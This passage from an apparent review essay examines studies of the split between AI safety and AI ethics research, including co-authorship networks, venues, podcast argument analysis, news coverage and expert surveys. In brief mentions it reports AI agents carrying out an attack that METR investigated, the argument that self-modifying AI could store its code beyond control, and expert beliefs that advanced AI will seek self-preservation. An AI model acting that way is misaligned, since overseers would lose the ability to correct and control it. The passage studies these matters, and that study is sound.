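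The paper also includes a second network, which links papers that share an author. Homophily was lower in this network, at 71.2% overall and 46.5% for safety papers, so more than half of the ties from safety papers led to ethics papers. Prolific authors strongly influence this figure, because an author with 20 papers creates 190 ties, while an author with two creates only one. When Roytburg and Miller removed the 400 best-connected papers, homophily among safety papers rose to 62.0%.

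### The people in the middle

Roytburg and Miller examined the shortest co-authorship paths between safety and ethics researchers, meaning those that connect two people in the fewest steps. The 1% of authors with the most co-authors were on 58.0% of these paths, and the top 5% were on 88.1%. Roytburg and Miller took this as evidence that contact between the fields depends on a few brokers and would collapse without them.

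Most people who fly between two small cities change planes at a large hub. This would still be true if someone split the cities into two groups by coin toss, so it isn't evidence that the groups are divided. Roytburg and Miller ran nearly the same test. In one comparison, they kept the network and shuffled the group labels. In another, they kept each author's number of ties but rewired the ties at random.

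| Network | Paths through the top 1% | Paths through the top 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Real ties, real labels | 58.0% | 88.1% |
| Real ties, shuffled labels | 52.9% | 86.4% |
| Rewired ties | 38.3% | 77.0% |

When the labels are assigned at random, nearly as many of the paths run through the same people. The divide between safety and ethics adds about five percentage points to the first figure and less than two to the second. Both differences are statistically significant, but nearly all of the concentration comes from how AI researchers collaborate in general.

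The evidence of fragility has the same weakness. Roytburg and Miller write that removing the best-connected authors cut the paths much faster than in the comparison networks, but their results for shuffled labels contradict this. After they removed 200 authors, the top 5% carried 50.8% of the paths in the real network and 47.5% in the shuffled one, falls of 37 and 39 points respectively. They also emphasise that the top 1% carried no paths after they removed 100 authors. But 1% of 4,564 is about 46 people, so the original top 1% had already been removed by then, and the figure fell to zero in both comparison networks too.

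The abstract also mistakenly attributes more than 85% of the bridging connections to 5% of *papers*, although the analysis counted authors. Roytburg and Miller (2026) kept this wording when they published the paper in a conference's proceedings.

Their evidence on distance is somewhat better. Within five steps, 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs were connected, compared with the 21.5% expected from random labels. But only 15.0% of ethics–ethics pairs were, against 23.6% of safety–safety pairs. An ethics researcher was therefore slightly more likely to be within five steps of a safety researcher than of another ethics researcher. The ethics field is itself scattered, and averaging the two fields hides this.

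The expected figure of 21.5% also looks too high, since the average for all pairs of pure safety and pure ethics authors is between 18% and 19%. It probably includes mixed authors, who are better connected. By seven steps, the difference between pairs in the same field and pairs in different fields was no longer statistically significant.

### Who counts as a safety researcher

The network's safety side is also much broader than the AI safety community. *Whose Safety?*, a 2026 study by Silva and Serena Oduro, used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences. It defined safety as work on aligning, interpreting and securing highly capable systems, and put robustness and explanation for ordinary systems in a separate class. Silva matched 4,317 of the papers with Roytburg and Miller's earlier dataset. The two classifications agreed on 81.1% of the ethics papers, but only 27.3%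 of the papers Roytburg and Miller had called safety met the narrower definition. Another 31.0% were about reliability, and 32.1% were general machine learning.

Someone who makes image classifiers more reliable may never have thought about loss of control. If this person rarely coauthors papers with ethics researchers, that is hardly evidence of a feud over existential risk. Roytburg and Miller also excluded preprints, although the safety community publishes much of its work outside conferences. Their network therefore includes many people outside that community and omits some of its members.

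Most of the divide between safety and ethics research disappears if "safety" is defined broadly enough. *The state of global AI safety research*, from ETO, a data project at Georgetown University, counted about 30,000 safety articles published between 2017 and 2022. The prominent clusters of articles included algorithmic fairness and gender bias, which most people would call ethics.

In a narrow selection of 200 hand-picked safety papers from 2015 to 2025, by contrast, more than 95% of the authors belong to a single connected network. Many of the authors best placed to link different groups have several affiliations, often because they moved between a university and a company in mid-career. The large AI companies publish many of the papers but are less central in the network than the leading universities. The network resembles a trading zone, in which universities, companies and non-profits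 exchange knowledge, money and computing power but stay independent.

The two findings are compatible, because one concerns links between safety and ethics and the other concerns links within safety. However, 200 papers is a small sample of a field this size, and selecting prominent papers by hand will tend to favour prominent, well-connected authors. Universities may also look more central than they are, because fellowship programmes draw mentors from universities and companies, and a fellow may list her university as her affiliation for work she did elsewhere.

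### Reading without writing together

Researchers in two fields could read each other's work closely without ever writing a paper together. Roytburg and Miller acknowledge this, but they preferred co-authorship to citations as a measure because a citation is harder to interpret. A researcher may cite a paper to dismiss it, or without having read it.

Later readers can easily lose the distinction. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) says the network study examined citation patterns and found "high degrees of citation homophily", but the study measured no citations. The same passage uses the result to recommend that conferences divide alignment papers into subareas, each with its own reviewers. Roytburg and Miller wanted reviewing panels that mix the fields, which is almost the opposite.

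A citation study would show whether safety and ethics researchers draw on each other's work. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) reports a similar analysis of about 49,800 AI papers, but it compares industry-funded research with other research. AI researchers increasingly cited work funded by large technology companies, while industry-funded papers cited relatively little work from outside industry. A co-authorship network would not show this imbalance. Citation totals are also less useful than a citation study, because they don't show who is citing the work. ETO found that safety articles averaged 33 citations, against 16 for AI articles generally, but these averages don't show whether any of the citations came from ethics researchers.

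Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh got closer to measuring who reads whom. They used a language model to check the full text of almost all of the 3,555 safety and ethics papers in their dataset for references to the other field. The model found no reference to safety in 75% of the ethics papers and no reference to ethics in 60% of the safety papers. Most of the remaining papers mentioned the other field without engaging with it.

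They also scored each paper on two scales from 1 to 4. One measured how seriously it discussed the other field's positions, and the other how far it combined the two fields' concerns. Papers that scored low on both, 95.4% of the total, they called "disengaged". The remaining 163 fell into three groups:

- 72 placed the two fields' concerns side by side without discussing how they conflict.
- 59 discussed the differences and also tried to build something useful to both.
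- 32 rejected the other field's framing outright.

The word "disengaged" is misleading. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tensions between the fields, but their scores measure only whether a paper discusses them. Someone writing about a new way to inspect a neural network may have no reason to mention the dispute. In Nguyen's terms, most of the 95.4% looks like a bubble. The 32 confrontational papers are better evidence of distrust, and they make up 1.5% of the ethics papers and 0.3% of the safety papers.

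The scores are also rather uncertain. When the authors scored 272 papers themselves, their agreement with the model was moderate for engagement and lower for integration. Agreement became substantial after they read the model's reasons and revised some of their own scores, so the second comparison wasn't independent.

The two fields overlap mostly on values. Researchers in both ask whose preferences an AI system should follow, and about a quarter of the 59 bridging papers address how to teach a system those preferences. Technical work on making systems resist attack is almost entirely separate, appearing in 20% of the disengaged papers and none of the bridging ones.

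Ethics and safety researchers sometimes make the same argument without noticing. For example, both have questioned whether tests of AI systems measure what they are meant to. Ethics researchers complain that many tests lack a definition of what they are supposed to measure. Safety researchers have found that a probe meant to detect whether a model represents a sentence as true may only detect whether the sentence contains the word "not".

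Separation does more damage when one field has evidence of a fault in the other's methods. Researchers have found that filters for toxic language, and some of the training meant to make chatbots harmless, work badly for speakers of African American English. These are safety measures, but the papers present the harm as an ethical problem. Silva found that only three of 254 papers focused on race described racial harm in the language of safety. Eight of 2,182 safety papers mentioned race.

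Silva concludes that the field decides what counts as a catastrophe by whose harm is at stake. The study does not rule out a simpler explanation, which is that its rules classified most papers on bias in language models as ethics papers. This partly explains why so few safety papers mention race, but not why the abstracts avoid safety language. The fields also rely on different evidence, with 1.1% of the safety papers using data from human participants, compared with 9.8% of the ethics papers. Whichever explanation is right, an engineer who reads only safety papers could easily miss the evidence that her filter harms people.

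### Why researchers stay apart

Interviews suggest that the barriers to collaboration across disciplines are largely practical. *Studying People to Study AI* combines a survey of 93 researchers with 17 interviews. Technical researchers reported the least such collaboration. But respondents from different disciplines largely agreed on the severity of four risks, including human extinction and biased decisions.

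Several interviewees described obstacles in their own careers. One doctoral student, whose adviser cared only about improving benchmark scores, was trying to fit social questions into a thesis that still looked like ordinary AI research. Another researcher avoided studies with human participants because she feared that her theoretical colleagues would dismiss them as "woman research". A philosopher found it hard to meet experts on how people use AI.

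Researchers also disagree about how far to trust qualitative evidence. A technical interviewee suspected that qualitative results were easier to manipulate than numbers. A sociotechnical researcher answered that one can learn a lot by asking ten people the right questions. If neither group accepts the other's evidence, introducing them to each other won't be enough to join their networks.

These accounts probably understate the hostility, because most participants were recruited through a conference meant to bring the two fields together. Researchers who want nothing to do with the other side seldom attend such conferences.

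### Sharing a conference

Safety and ethics researchers already share venues. In Silva's count, 97.1% of safety papers and 65.8% of ethics papers appeared at the large machine learning and language conferences. In 2025, those conferences published 1,255 safety papers and 836 ethics papers. But NeurIPS, the largest, accepted 5,286 main-track papers that year, so a researcher from either field can spend a week there without hearing anything from the other.

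The specialist ethics conferences are small enough for people to meet, but few safety researchers publish there. FAccT, AIES and EAAMO (a smaller conference on access and inequality) published 1,708 papers between 2020 and 2025, of which Silva classed 63 as safety papers.

Knowing that two groups use the same venue is less informative than knowing who is allowed in, what counts as an argument there, whether anyone has to answer critics, and who listens.

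| Venue | Who may enter | What counts as an argument | Who answers critics | Main audience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LessWrong | Anyone, though moderators screen newcomers | A reasoned post, which readers vote up or down | Authors, if they choose | AI safety community |
| Alignment Forum | Anyone may read; only members post directly | Mostly technical work on alignment | Authors, if they choose | Alignment researchers |
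| FAccT and AIES | Anyone whose paper passes review | Research in computing, law, philosophy and social science | Authors, to satisfy reviewers | AI ethics community |
| IASEAI conference | Accepted authors and other attendees | Research from both fields | Authors, to satisfy reviewers | Both communities |
| International AI Safety Report | Invited experts and government nominees | Published evidence | The writers, during drafting | Governments |
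| Government summits | Invited delegations | Speeches and negotiated statements | Nobody has to | Governments and companies |
| International Dialogues on AI Safety | Invited scientists and policy experts | Discussion that leads to a joint statement | Participants, in the room | Scientists and governments |
| Citizens' assemblies | Randomly selected members of the public | Expert briefings and group discussion | Experts, when citizens question them | The body that set up the assembly |

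### Forums and specialist conferences

LessWrong is the most open of the expert venues. A newcomer needs no degree or institutional affiliation to post, and an objection can get a reply within hours. Raemon and Noosphere89 had their exchange about selection effects there. But established users' votes count for more, so a critic's objection becomes prominent only if they find it reasonable. A post there also does little for a university ethicist's career, so she has little reason to write one.

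The Alignment Forum is more selective about who can contribute. Its posts also appear on LessWrong, where non-members can comment, and members can promote good contributions from there to the Forum. This selectiveness keeps the discussion technical, but a critic who rejects the community's basic assumptions first has to impress people who hold them.

At FAccT and AIES, authors have to satisfy reviewers before publication, so they can't ignore every critic, but the reviewers mostly come from the same field. Interviews with people harmed by an algorithm are normal evidence at FAccT, while a chain of reasoning about machines that don't exist yet would probably be harder to get accepted. The reverse is likely on the Alignment Forum. Each venue filters out some bad arguments but may also filter out the kind of argument the other community relies on.

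The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) set up its conference to bring the fields together. Roytburg and Miller welcomed it but noted that its call for papers still put safety and ethics in separate tracks. Interviewees in *Studying People to Study AI* were also only partly satisfied with the 2026 conference. One said that "the safety groups have money and presence", and another that the attempts at bridging "didn't quite work this year". These comments fit the pattern of people sharing a venue without discussing their differences, but two comments can't establish that the conference failed.

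Roytburg and Miller propose, among other remedies, tracks that require technical and social scientists to write together and review panels drawn from both fields. Mixed review is probably the more useful idea, because authors would have to answer critics who don't share their assumptions. But it could also favor uncontroversial papers if each reviewer rejects the other field's evidence. Proposals for a broader truce between the two communities also have to address accusations about motives and money, which review panels can't settle.

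### Expert reports, summits and dialogues

The International AI Safety Report probably does the most to get experts who disagree to work on a common text. Governments agreed to commission it at the Bletchley Park summit in 2023, and Yoshua Bengio chairs it. Contributors to the 2026 edition include Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, who warn of loss of control, and Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who have criticised predictions of imminent catastrophe. Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who studied the divide with Gyevnár, and the sociologist Alondra Nelson also contributed.

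Roytburg and Miller complain that the first full edition, in January 2025, concentrated on technical control and existential risk and largely neglected bias and fairness. This is somewhat harsh, since that edition had a section on bias. A different limitation of the format is that a minister who reads the report learns what the experts could agree to write down and where they still differ, but not how one of them would answer another's best objection. An outside critic can publish a reply, but the writers don't have to respond.

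Government summits reach a more powerful audience but have weaker rules for argument. At Bletchley Park, the United States, China and other countries signed a declaration that recognised the potential for catastrophic harm from AI. More than 100 civil society organisations and individuals had already complained in an open letter that the organisers had marginalised the communities and workers most affected by AI. Later hosts, in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi, broadened the agenda, but the host still chooses it. Delegates also negotiate wording that every government can accept, so a delegate can get a claim removed without giving any reason to think it false.

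Chinese and Western researchers have fewer everyday opportunities to meet. ETO found that 40% of the safety articles it counted had American authors and 12% had Chinese authors, although it left out work published only in Chinese. Of the researchers surveyed for *Studying People to Study AI*, 91% lived in North America or Europe. A conference that joined safety and ethics could therefore still leave out much of the world's AI research.

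Since 2023, the International Dialogues on AI Safety have brought together small groups that include Bengio and Russell from the West and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang from China. In Beijing in 2024, the participants proposed several "red lines", one of which was that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without human approval. Meeting in private makes it easier for participants to admit doubts or change their minds, but it also means that outsiders cannot check how the group reached its conclusions, so most other people have to take the joint statement on trust.

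The same people also appear in several of these venues. At least seven contributors to the 2026 International AI Safety Report, including Bengio, Russell and Zhang, also co-wrote the *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a joint research agenda by Chinese and Western scientists. Repeated meetings build trust, which the simulated communities lacked when they split. But organisers choose people who are willing to talk to the other side, so the participants' agreement is a poor guide to what their colleagues at home believe.

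### Venues that include the public

The forums and conferences mainly connect experts with one another, and the reports, summits and dialogues connect experts with governments. Members of the public can read LessWrong or download the International AI Safety Report, but few do. Most hear about AI risk through news and podcasts, where they can't ask the expert a question. They can ask questions at a public lecture, but the audience there has chosen to come, as the Harvard event showed.

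Citizens' assemblies avoid much of this self-selection. Organisers invite people at random and choose a group that resembles the population in traits such as age, sex and education. Members hear from experts, question them and spend days discussing what to recommend. During the Bletchley Park summit, the British campaign group Connected by Data ran a small version, the People's Panel on AI, whose members followed public events around the summit and then wrote recommendations. In 2024 the Belgian government held a larger one, in which 60 residents discussed AI over three weekends.

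An assembly does well on most of the four tests. Nobody needs expertise to take part, and an expert who gives a bad answer has to face another question. What counts as an argument depends more on the organisers, who choose the speakers and the reading. If they invite only people who worry about present harms, or only people who worry about extinction, the members may never learn that experts disagree. Organisers can reduce this problem by letting each camp choose its speakers and letting the members call more.

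An assembly's main weakness is that few people take part. The 60 participants in Belgium had time to follow an argument, find the premise they doubted and ask about it, while the country's other eleven million or so residents received, at most, a list of recommendations.

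## What debates and news coverage pass on

Members of a citizens' assembly can interrupt an expert to ask for a missing step in an argument, but readers and listeners get only the reasons that a speaker gave and an editor kept. Researchers can study these reasons in large collections of transcripts and articles. Podcast transcripts show fairly clearly which points about AI people disagree on, while most studies of news coverage count the dangers that reporters mention and the people they quote.

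### Finding the reasons in an interview

Podcasts give a speaker more room for reasons than almost any other mass channel. Lex Fridman's interviews usually last two to three hours, and he presses guests on both the technical basis of their views and their values. Koçak and colleagues used episodes 1 to 493, released between April 2018 and March 2026, to find the points at which his guests' arguments about AI diverge. They worked in four steps:

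1. They split each transcript by guest, and language models summarised what the guest had said about AI's risks and effects.
2. Two models, DeepSeek and Claude, separately turned each summary into conclusions and supporting premises. A third, GPT-4.1, compared the two versions and produced a final one.
3. The models labelled every premise as a fact about the present or past, a forecast, a claim about cause and effect, a definition or a value judgment. They also supplied premises that the speaker had left unstated but needed.
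4. The researchers paired each optimistic conclusion with each pessimistic one on the same topic. The models decided whether one person could hold both and, if not, which premises clashed. They marked a clash as a "root" if it would remain after the speakers had settled all the others.

In one of these pairs, Yann LeCun argues against the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Besides making his arguments about AI assistants and countermeasures, LeCun says he expects superintelligence to arrive gradually, so engineers will first build a system as smart as a cat and add guardrails as they go. He compares this to jet engines, which engineers made safe by refining the design over decades. He also argues that if some AI systems go rogue, people can use the good ones against them. He concludes that the catastrophic risks are overstated and manageable.

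Yampolskiy predicts that AI systems will keep learning and eventually modify themselves. He argues that keeping such a system safe permanently would mean writing the most complex software ever made without a single bug, then keeping it bug-free for a century or more. Nobody has done this with complex software (a premise he left unstated and the models supplied). Mathematical proof can approach certainty about a program but never reach it, and a system that rewrites itself can store parts of its code elsewhere. An existential catastrophe also allows no second attempt. He concludes that permanent control of superintelligence is as impossible as a perpetual motion machine.

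The models found seven clashes between these arguments, three of them roots:

- Will AI become more capable slowly enough for safety measures to keep up?
- Could good AI systems make a catastrophic failure recoverable?
- Does the history of countermeasures tell us anything about a danger that allows no second chance?

The other four, including whether the jet engine or the perpetual motion machine is the better comparison, depend on the question about speed.

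Koçak and colleagues say that this isn't a clash of values, since both men regard extinction as unacceptable, but that judgment may be premature. One person could perhaps hold both men's conclusions, just as most people who fly believe that the risk is manageable and that nobody can guarantee their safety. Whether a small remaining risk of extinction is tolerable is a question of value, and neither man's argument, as the models extracted it, contains an answer.

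### Where the two sides divide

The researchers ran this comparison for existential risk, jobs and human relationships. For existential risk, they compared 9,182 pairs of arguments, 82.0% of which had conflicting conclusions. The table gives the share of root disagreements that concerned each type of premise. The figures in brackets are the expected shares if people disagreed about each type in proportion to how often they used it.

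| Topic | Facts | Forecasts | Cause and effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risk | 19.0% (38.6%) | 25.7% (10.7%) | 40.1% (28.6%) |
| Jobs | 7.5% (33.8%) | 47.8% (18.9%) | 37.8% (29.0%) |
| Human relationships | 6.9% (34.2%) | 10.7% (12.1%) | 42.3% (24.0%) |

According to the paper, opposing sides "rarely divide over current facts". "Rarely" is a little strong for existential risk, where the models labelled almost a fifth of the roots factual. But some of those are hardly about current facts. For example, one was the question about the history of countermeasures, and LeCun and Yampolskiy could agree on every event in that history and still disagree about whether it applies to AI.

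Values mattered most in the debate about relationships. Eugenia Kuyda, who builds AI companions, said they reduce loneliness. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman didn't dispute her measurements, but he doubted that comfort from an artificial partner is the kind of good that matters. Disagreements over values were more common on this topic than expected (33.4% against 25.6%), though the sample was too small to rule out chance. Only about a quarter of the pairs on relationships conflicted.

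A reporter who carefully explains what today's systems can do is therefore covering what the two sides mostly agree on. To convey their disagreement, she has to explain how each side thinks a catastrophe would happen or fail to happen. This is hard because speakers left about a third of their claims about cause and effect unstated, though they stated over 90% of their factual premises and forecasts.

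### Checks on the method

Two doctoral students checked the extraction by identifying the conclusions and premises in thirty summaries themselves, then judging the models' versions. In November 2025, one or both had reservations about 11 of 109 chains of reasoning. By June 2026, after the researchers had improved the method, both students accepted 196 of 200 without reservation, and neither found anything invented.

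This is a good result for a limited test. The students compared the chains with summaries written by language models, so they couldn't notice where the models had dropped or tidied up an argument. They also checked only the extraction, but the main finding depends on how models identified conflicting conclusions and classified each conflict as being about facts or forecasts.

Fridman's choice of guests probably matters more. He decides who gets three hours to explain themselves, and a guest has to answer only him. LeCun and Yampolskiy appeared fifteen episodes apart, so neither had to reply to the other, and a listener who heard both had to compare their premises without help. The detailed comparisons leave out biased decisions by AI systems, so the results may not hold for a debate between, say, an ethics researcher and an alignment researcher. For existential risk, Koçak and colleagues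 cite some independent support from a project that brought opposing experts together for months and also traced their disagreement to forecasts and causal models.

### Which risks reach the news

*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), the largest news study cited here, covers 42,853 English-language articles about AI from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. GPT-4o classified 16,312 of them as describing a negative effect of AI and sorted the effects into categories adapted from government and company policies. One article could fall into several categories.

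| Type of risk | Share of the 16,312 articles |
|---|---|
| Societal, including jobs and political manipulation | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related, including privacy and discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive, including over-reliance and mental health | 14.2% |
| Harmful content | 8.3% |
| Existential | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

Existential risk therefore appeared in about 1,180 articles, less than 3% of those the researchers collected. Discrimination alone appeared in 13.0% of the articles that described a harm. The number of articles mentioning existential risk was therefore too small to crowd present harms out of the news before late 2024. Existential risk could still have taken more of the front pages, which the study did not measure.

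The percentages are approximate because GPT-4o was not very good at the sorting. On a test set that two of the researchers had labelled, it scored 0.60 out of 1 on a measure that combines the share of relevant items it found with the share of its labels that were right. The researchers kept only the categories for which it found at least 70% of the relevant examples.

The same researchers got a much better score, 0.90, in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), a study of 12,385 articles from six countries over the same period. It used seven categories from an MIT risk database. Economic and environmental harms appeared in 44.6% of South African articles and 25.1% of Israeli ones. Misuse by malicious people appeared in 38.6% of Australian articles and 31.1% of American ones.

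However, the MIT scheme has no separate category for existential risk. It groups extinction with ordinary failures, such as a chatbot whose guardrails are easy to break. This category appeared in 20.0% of American articles. Anyone who read that figure as coverage of existential risk would think the subject nearly three times as common as the 27-country study suggests.

Counting articles by category can also hide opposite arguments. In the American part of the sample, discrimination and toxic content came up in 36.1% of articles from right-wing outlets and 24.9% from left-wing ones. The right-wing outlets complained that chatbots were biased against conservatives and that Google's image generator had depicted the American founders as people of colour. The left-wing outlets reported on mortgage software that discriminated against applicants of colour, and on a face-recognition error that led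 police to arrest a woman who was eight months pregnant. Similarly, in the category for failures, right-wing outlets concentrated on extinction and loss of control, and left-wing outlets on systems that don't work well enough.

Smaller studies also find that coverage is more about the present than the distant future. Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, analysed three leading American dailies and found a cautious tone, with more attention to everyday uses and current effects than to speculation. But worry about losing control is not new in the press. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) describes Fast and Horvitz's analysis of 30 years of *New York Times* coverage, which found that both this worry and hopes for healthcare were growing. The same review calls research on AI discourse at this scale "relatively small".

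### Whether a reason comes with the warning

Allaham and colleagues coded which risk an article mentioned, but not the argument for it. An article that quotes someone saying AI could end humanity counts the same as one that explains how. So the 7.2% measures how often the subject came up, and doesn't show how many of those articles gave an argument. Linehan (2026) complains in an Irish Times column, *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?*, that the coverage leaves people "uncomfortably short on answers".

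A researcher could test that complaint by applying the podcast method to news. For every warning or reassurance in an article, she would need to record whether it comes with a premise, what type of premise it is, and whether a reader could check it. For example, an executive who reassures readers that people have always adapted to new technology gives a reason but leaves out most of the steps in the argument.

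News articles would almost certainly contain fewer premises than Fridman's interviews because they are shorter. It would be fairer to compare AI coverage with coverage of another disputed risk, such as a new drug or a nuclear plant. If reporters explain those dangers more fully in the same space, length doesn't explain why AI coverage leaves premises out.

### English and other languages

North American readers might reasonably conclude from their newspapers that the world is anxious about AI. In *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) compared 8,924 articles about AI published between January 2022 and September 2024 by 12 English-language news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East. They used GPT-4o and Gemini to summarise the moral of each article in a sentence and reduce it to keywords, then grouped keywords about risk, ethics, regulation and harm as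 "caution".

North American articles were 15.1 percentage points more likely to carry a cautious moral than articles from other regions. To find out whether AI was the reason, Piper and Pearman compared them with 4,000 articles that their search had retrieved but that were not mainly about AI. About 33% of the North American articles on AI were negative, compared with 13–15% in the other regions. But 41% of the North American comparison articles were negative, so the region's press was more negative about other subjects than about AI.

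When the researchers adjusted for how negative each article was, the gap in caution fell to 5.0 points. But warning about AI is likely to make an article negative, so the adjustment probably also removed some of the caution they wanted to measure. The comparison articles are stronger evidence that North American journalism is negative in general.

Every article in the study was in English. English-language newspapers in China and the Middle East write largely for foreigners and expatriates, and may cover AI differently from papers in Chinese or Arabic. The two studies by Allaham and colleagues also used only English-language articles, which is a serious limitation for countries such as India and South Africa, where much of the press uses other languages.

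The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* reports a comparison of AI coverage in three languages, using *The New York Times*, the Dutch *De Volkskrant* and the Brazilian *Folha de S.Paulo* from June 2020 to September 2023. The comparison found less hype than critics of the press had assumed. It also found a recurring theme of "open-ended technological inevitability", in which AI is certain to come but where it leads is in doubt. Three newspapers are too few to show how English-language coverage in general differs from coverage in other languages. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) notes that the vast majority of existing studies use only American or British sources.

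### Who counts as an expert

After Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026, the science writer Philip Ball complained in Prospect that reporters assumed the people making the technology must know best. He quotes the linguist Emily Bender, who objects to "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". On their account, reporters believe people from the AI industry whether they promote the technology or fear it, and either ignore critics or put them in a "sceptics box". Ball accepts that AI is already doing serious harm, but objects that the industry has been able to decide which harms everyone discusses.

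The reply is that insiders have seen systems that outsiders have not, which has some merit. Singal points out in *Will AI Kill You?* that OpenAI decided in late September not to release its latest model because of safety concerns, so only people with inside access know how it behaves. He also notes that when OpenAI let the auditor METR investigate an attack by its AI agents in July, it restricted what METR could examine.

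The computer scientist Cal Newport attributes the insiders' alarm to rationalism rather than to hidden evidence. Rationalism is a movement around Silicon Valley that promotes clear reasoning, and its members, he says, assume that AI will transform the world. Newport contrasts them with calmer figures such as Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia. Singal replies that nobody has more reason than Huang to oppose a panic. Huang is also an insider, and in the Fridman interviews guests from industry were somewhat less likely than others to reach pessimistic conclusions, so deferring to insiders doesn't by itself favour either side.

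Inside access also helps with some claims more than others. Someone who has tested an unreleased model knows more about what it can do now, and can perhaps forecast the next one better. But the disputes in the podcasts were mostly about forecasts and causes. Testing the model helps her little in judging whether good AI systems could contain a rogue one, and almost not at all in judging what unemployment would do to a town.

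The available counts show that industry voices are common in AI coverage. The Reuters Institute's *An Industry-Led Debate* covered eight months of reporting in six British outlets in 2018. Nearly 60% of the articles were tied to industry products, initiatives or announcements, according to the institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*. Industry supplied 33% of the sources, almost twice the share from universities. Tech Policy Press' *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence* analyzed *The New York Times* and found that 67% of the people quoted worked in commercial technology.

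News mentions of academics are also concentrated on very few people, according to the Reuters Institute's *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?*, which tracked the 150 most cited AI academics in Britain and the United States. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* appears to describe the same study, and reports that ten scholars received 70% of "the media space". If it is the same study, the 70% must be a share of those academics' mentions, which is much less than 70% of all AI coverage.

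None of these counts shows that reporters defer to insiders who give *warnings*. Many of the industry sources were presumably talking about a product, and Vicsek and colleagues found that the tone was more positive when only developers or vendors spoke about their own tools. Insiders also don't always lead the argument about catastrophe. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024) found that Swedish articles on long-term risk came mostly from academics in mathematics, economics or philosophy. Computer scientists were the largest group of academic authors, but none of them wrote an article on long-term risk.

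To decide between Ball and Bender on one side and the insiders' defenders on the other, a content analysis would have to record four things about each quoted speaker:

- *Access*: whether she has worked with the system she is describing. Her employer is a poor substitute, because a company's marketing director may never have tested its models.
- *Claim*: whether she is describing what a system does now, forecasting what later systems will do, or predicting effects on society.
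- *Support*: whether she gives a reason or evidence that a reader could check.
- *Treatment*: whether the reporter calls her an expert or a sceptic, asks for evidence, or puts a rebuttal directly after her words.

The researcher could then compare insiders and outsiders who make the same kind of claim with the same support. The defence is reasonable if reporters defer to insiders only about the behaviour of systems the insiders have used, but Ball and Bender are right if reporters defer to them just as much about extinction or unemployment.

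Tech Policy Press's analysis of the *New York Times* comes closest to this test. It found that the paper typically quoted industry insiders as the "experts" on what a technology could do and presented outside experts as sceptics or contrarians, whatever the substance of their claims. The treatment of outside experts supports Bender, but both sides would expect the reliance on insiders, who are supposed to know what the technology can do. *Who dominates the discourse on ChatGPT?*, a study of German newspapers, sorts speakers by their kind of AI expertise, which would help with the question of access. But counting who appears, even by kind of expertise, doesn't show how reporters treat them, so the dispute remains open.

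Even a perfect content analysis would show only how much reporters defer to insiders. To learn whether insiders deserve that deference, researchers would have to collect their claims about unreleased systems, wait until outsiders could test those systems, and check whether the claims were more accurate than outsiders' earlier guesses.

### What a collection of articles cannot show

The news studies also miss much of what newspapers published. For their 27-country study, Allaham and colleagues had 163,314 links to suitable articles but could download only 26.2%, mainly because of paywalls and dead pages. Their results therefore over-represent free outlets. The data also end in October 2024, almost two years before extinction became front-page news, so the figure of 7.2% may be badly out of date.

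Each article also counts once, however many people read it. Someone who reads only the headline, or hears the story from a friend, may receive a different argument from the one the researchers coded. On social media, platforms choose which posts each user sees, so a simple count of posts would give a thousand that nobody opens more weight than one that reaches millions.

A match between coverage and opinion also doesn't show which caused the other. Newspapers may make readers worry about jobs, but editors also commission stories about what their readers already worry about. Popular podcast hosts may likewise invite the guests their audiences want to hear. The transcript of Yampolskiy's interview doesn't show whether listeners came away persuaded or more sceptical.

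## Surveys of what experts and the public know and believe

Transcripts and articles record what people said about AI, but researchers have to survey audiences to learn what they took in. Most surveys measure only respondents' conclusions, such as whether they think AI is dangerous. A few also cover what respondents have heard of or what worries them most, which comes closer to showing whether an argument reached them.

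### What AI experts have heard of

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts on how well they knew the ideas behind the case for AI safety. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.) Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written papers for the NeurIPS conference, and about a tenth replied. The mailing list also included about 100 doctoral students, about 20 LinkedIn contacts, and researchers from the Cambridge fellowship during which Field ran the study. Most of the safety researchers came from the fellowship. Two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% worked in AI safety.

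| Concept | Meaning | Had never heard of it, or had only heard of it | Knew it well or fairly well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment problem | Getting AI systems to pursue human values reliably | 33% | 47% |
| Scalable oversight | Supervising systems that are more capable than people | 58% | 23% |
| Instrumental convergence | The tendency of agents with different goals to share subgoals, such as staying switched on | 63% | 21% |
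| Coherent extrapolated volition | Designing AI to pursue what people would want if they were wiser and better informed | 77% | 8% |

In Field's survey, 21% of respondents knew instrumental convergence (the idea behind Russell's coffee-fetching robot) well or fairly well, and about another 16% knew a little about it. The abstract mistakenly gives 21% as the share who had *heard of* it.

Experts can also know an idea without knowing its name. In the same survey, 43% had at most heard of "empirical risk minimization", the textbook name for choosing the model that makes the fewest errors on its training data, though many of them probably do this every week. While 63% barely recognised "instrumental convergence", 51% agreed that sufficiently advanced AI systems will develop drives towards self-preservation and control, so at least one expert in seven must have accepted the idea without knowing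 the term.

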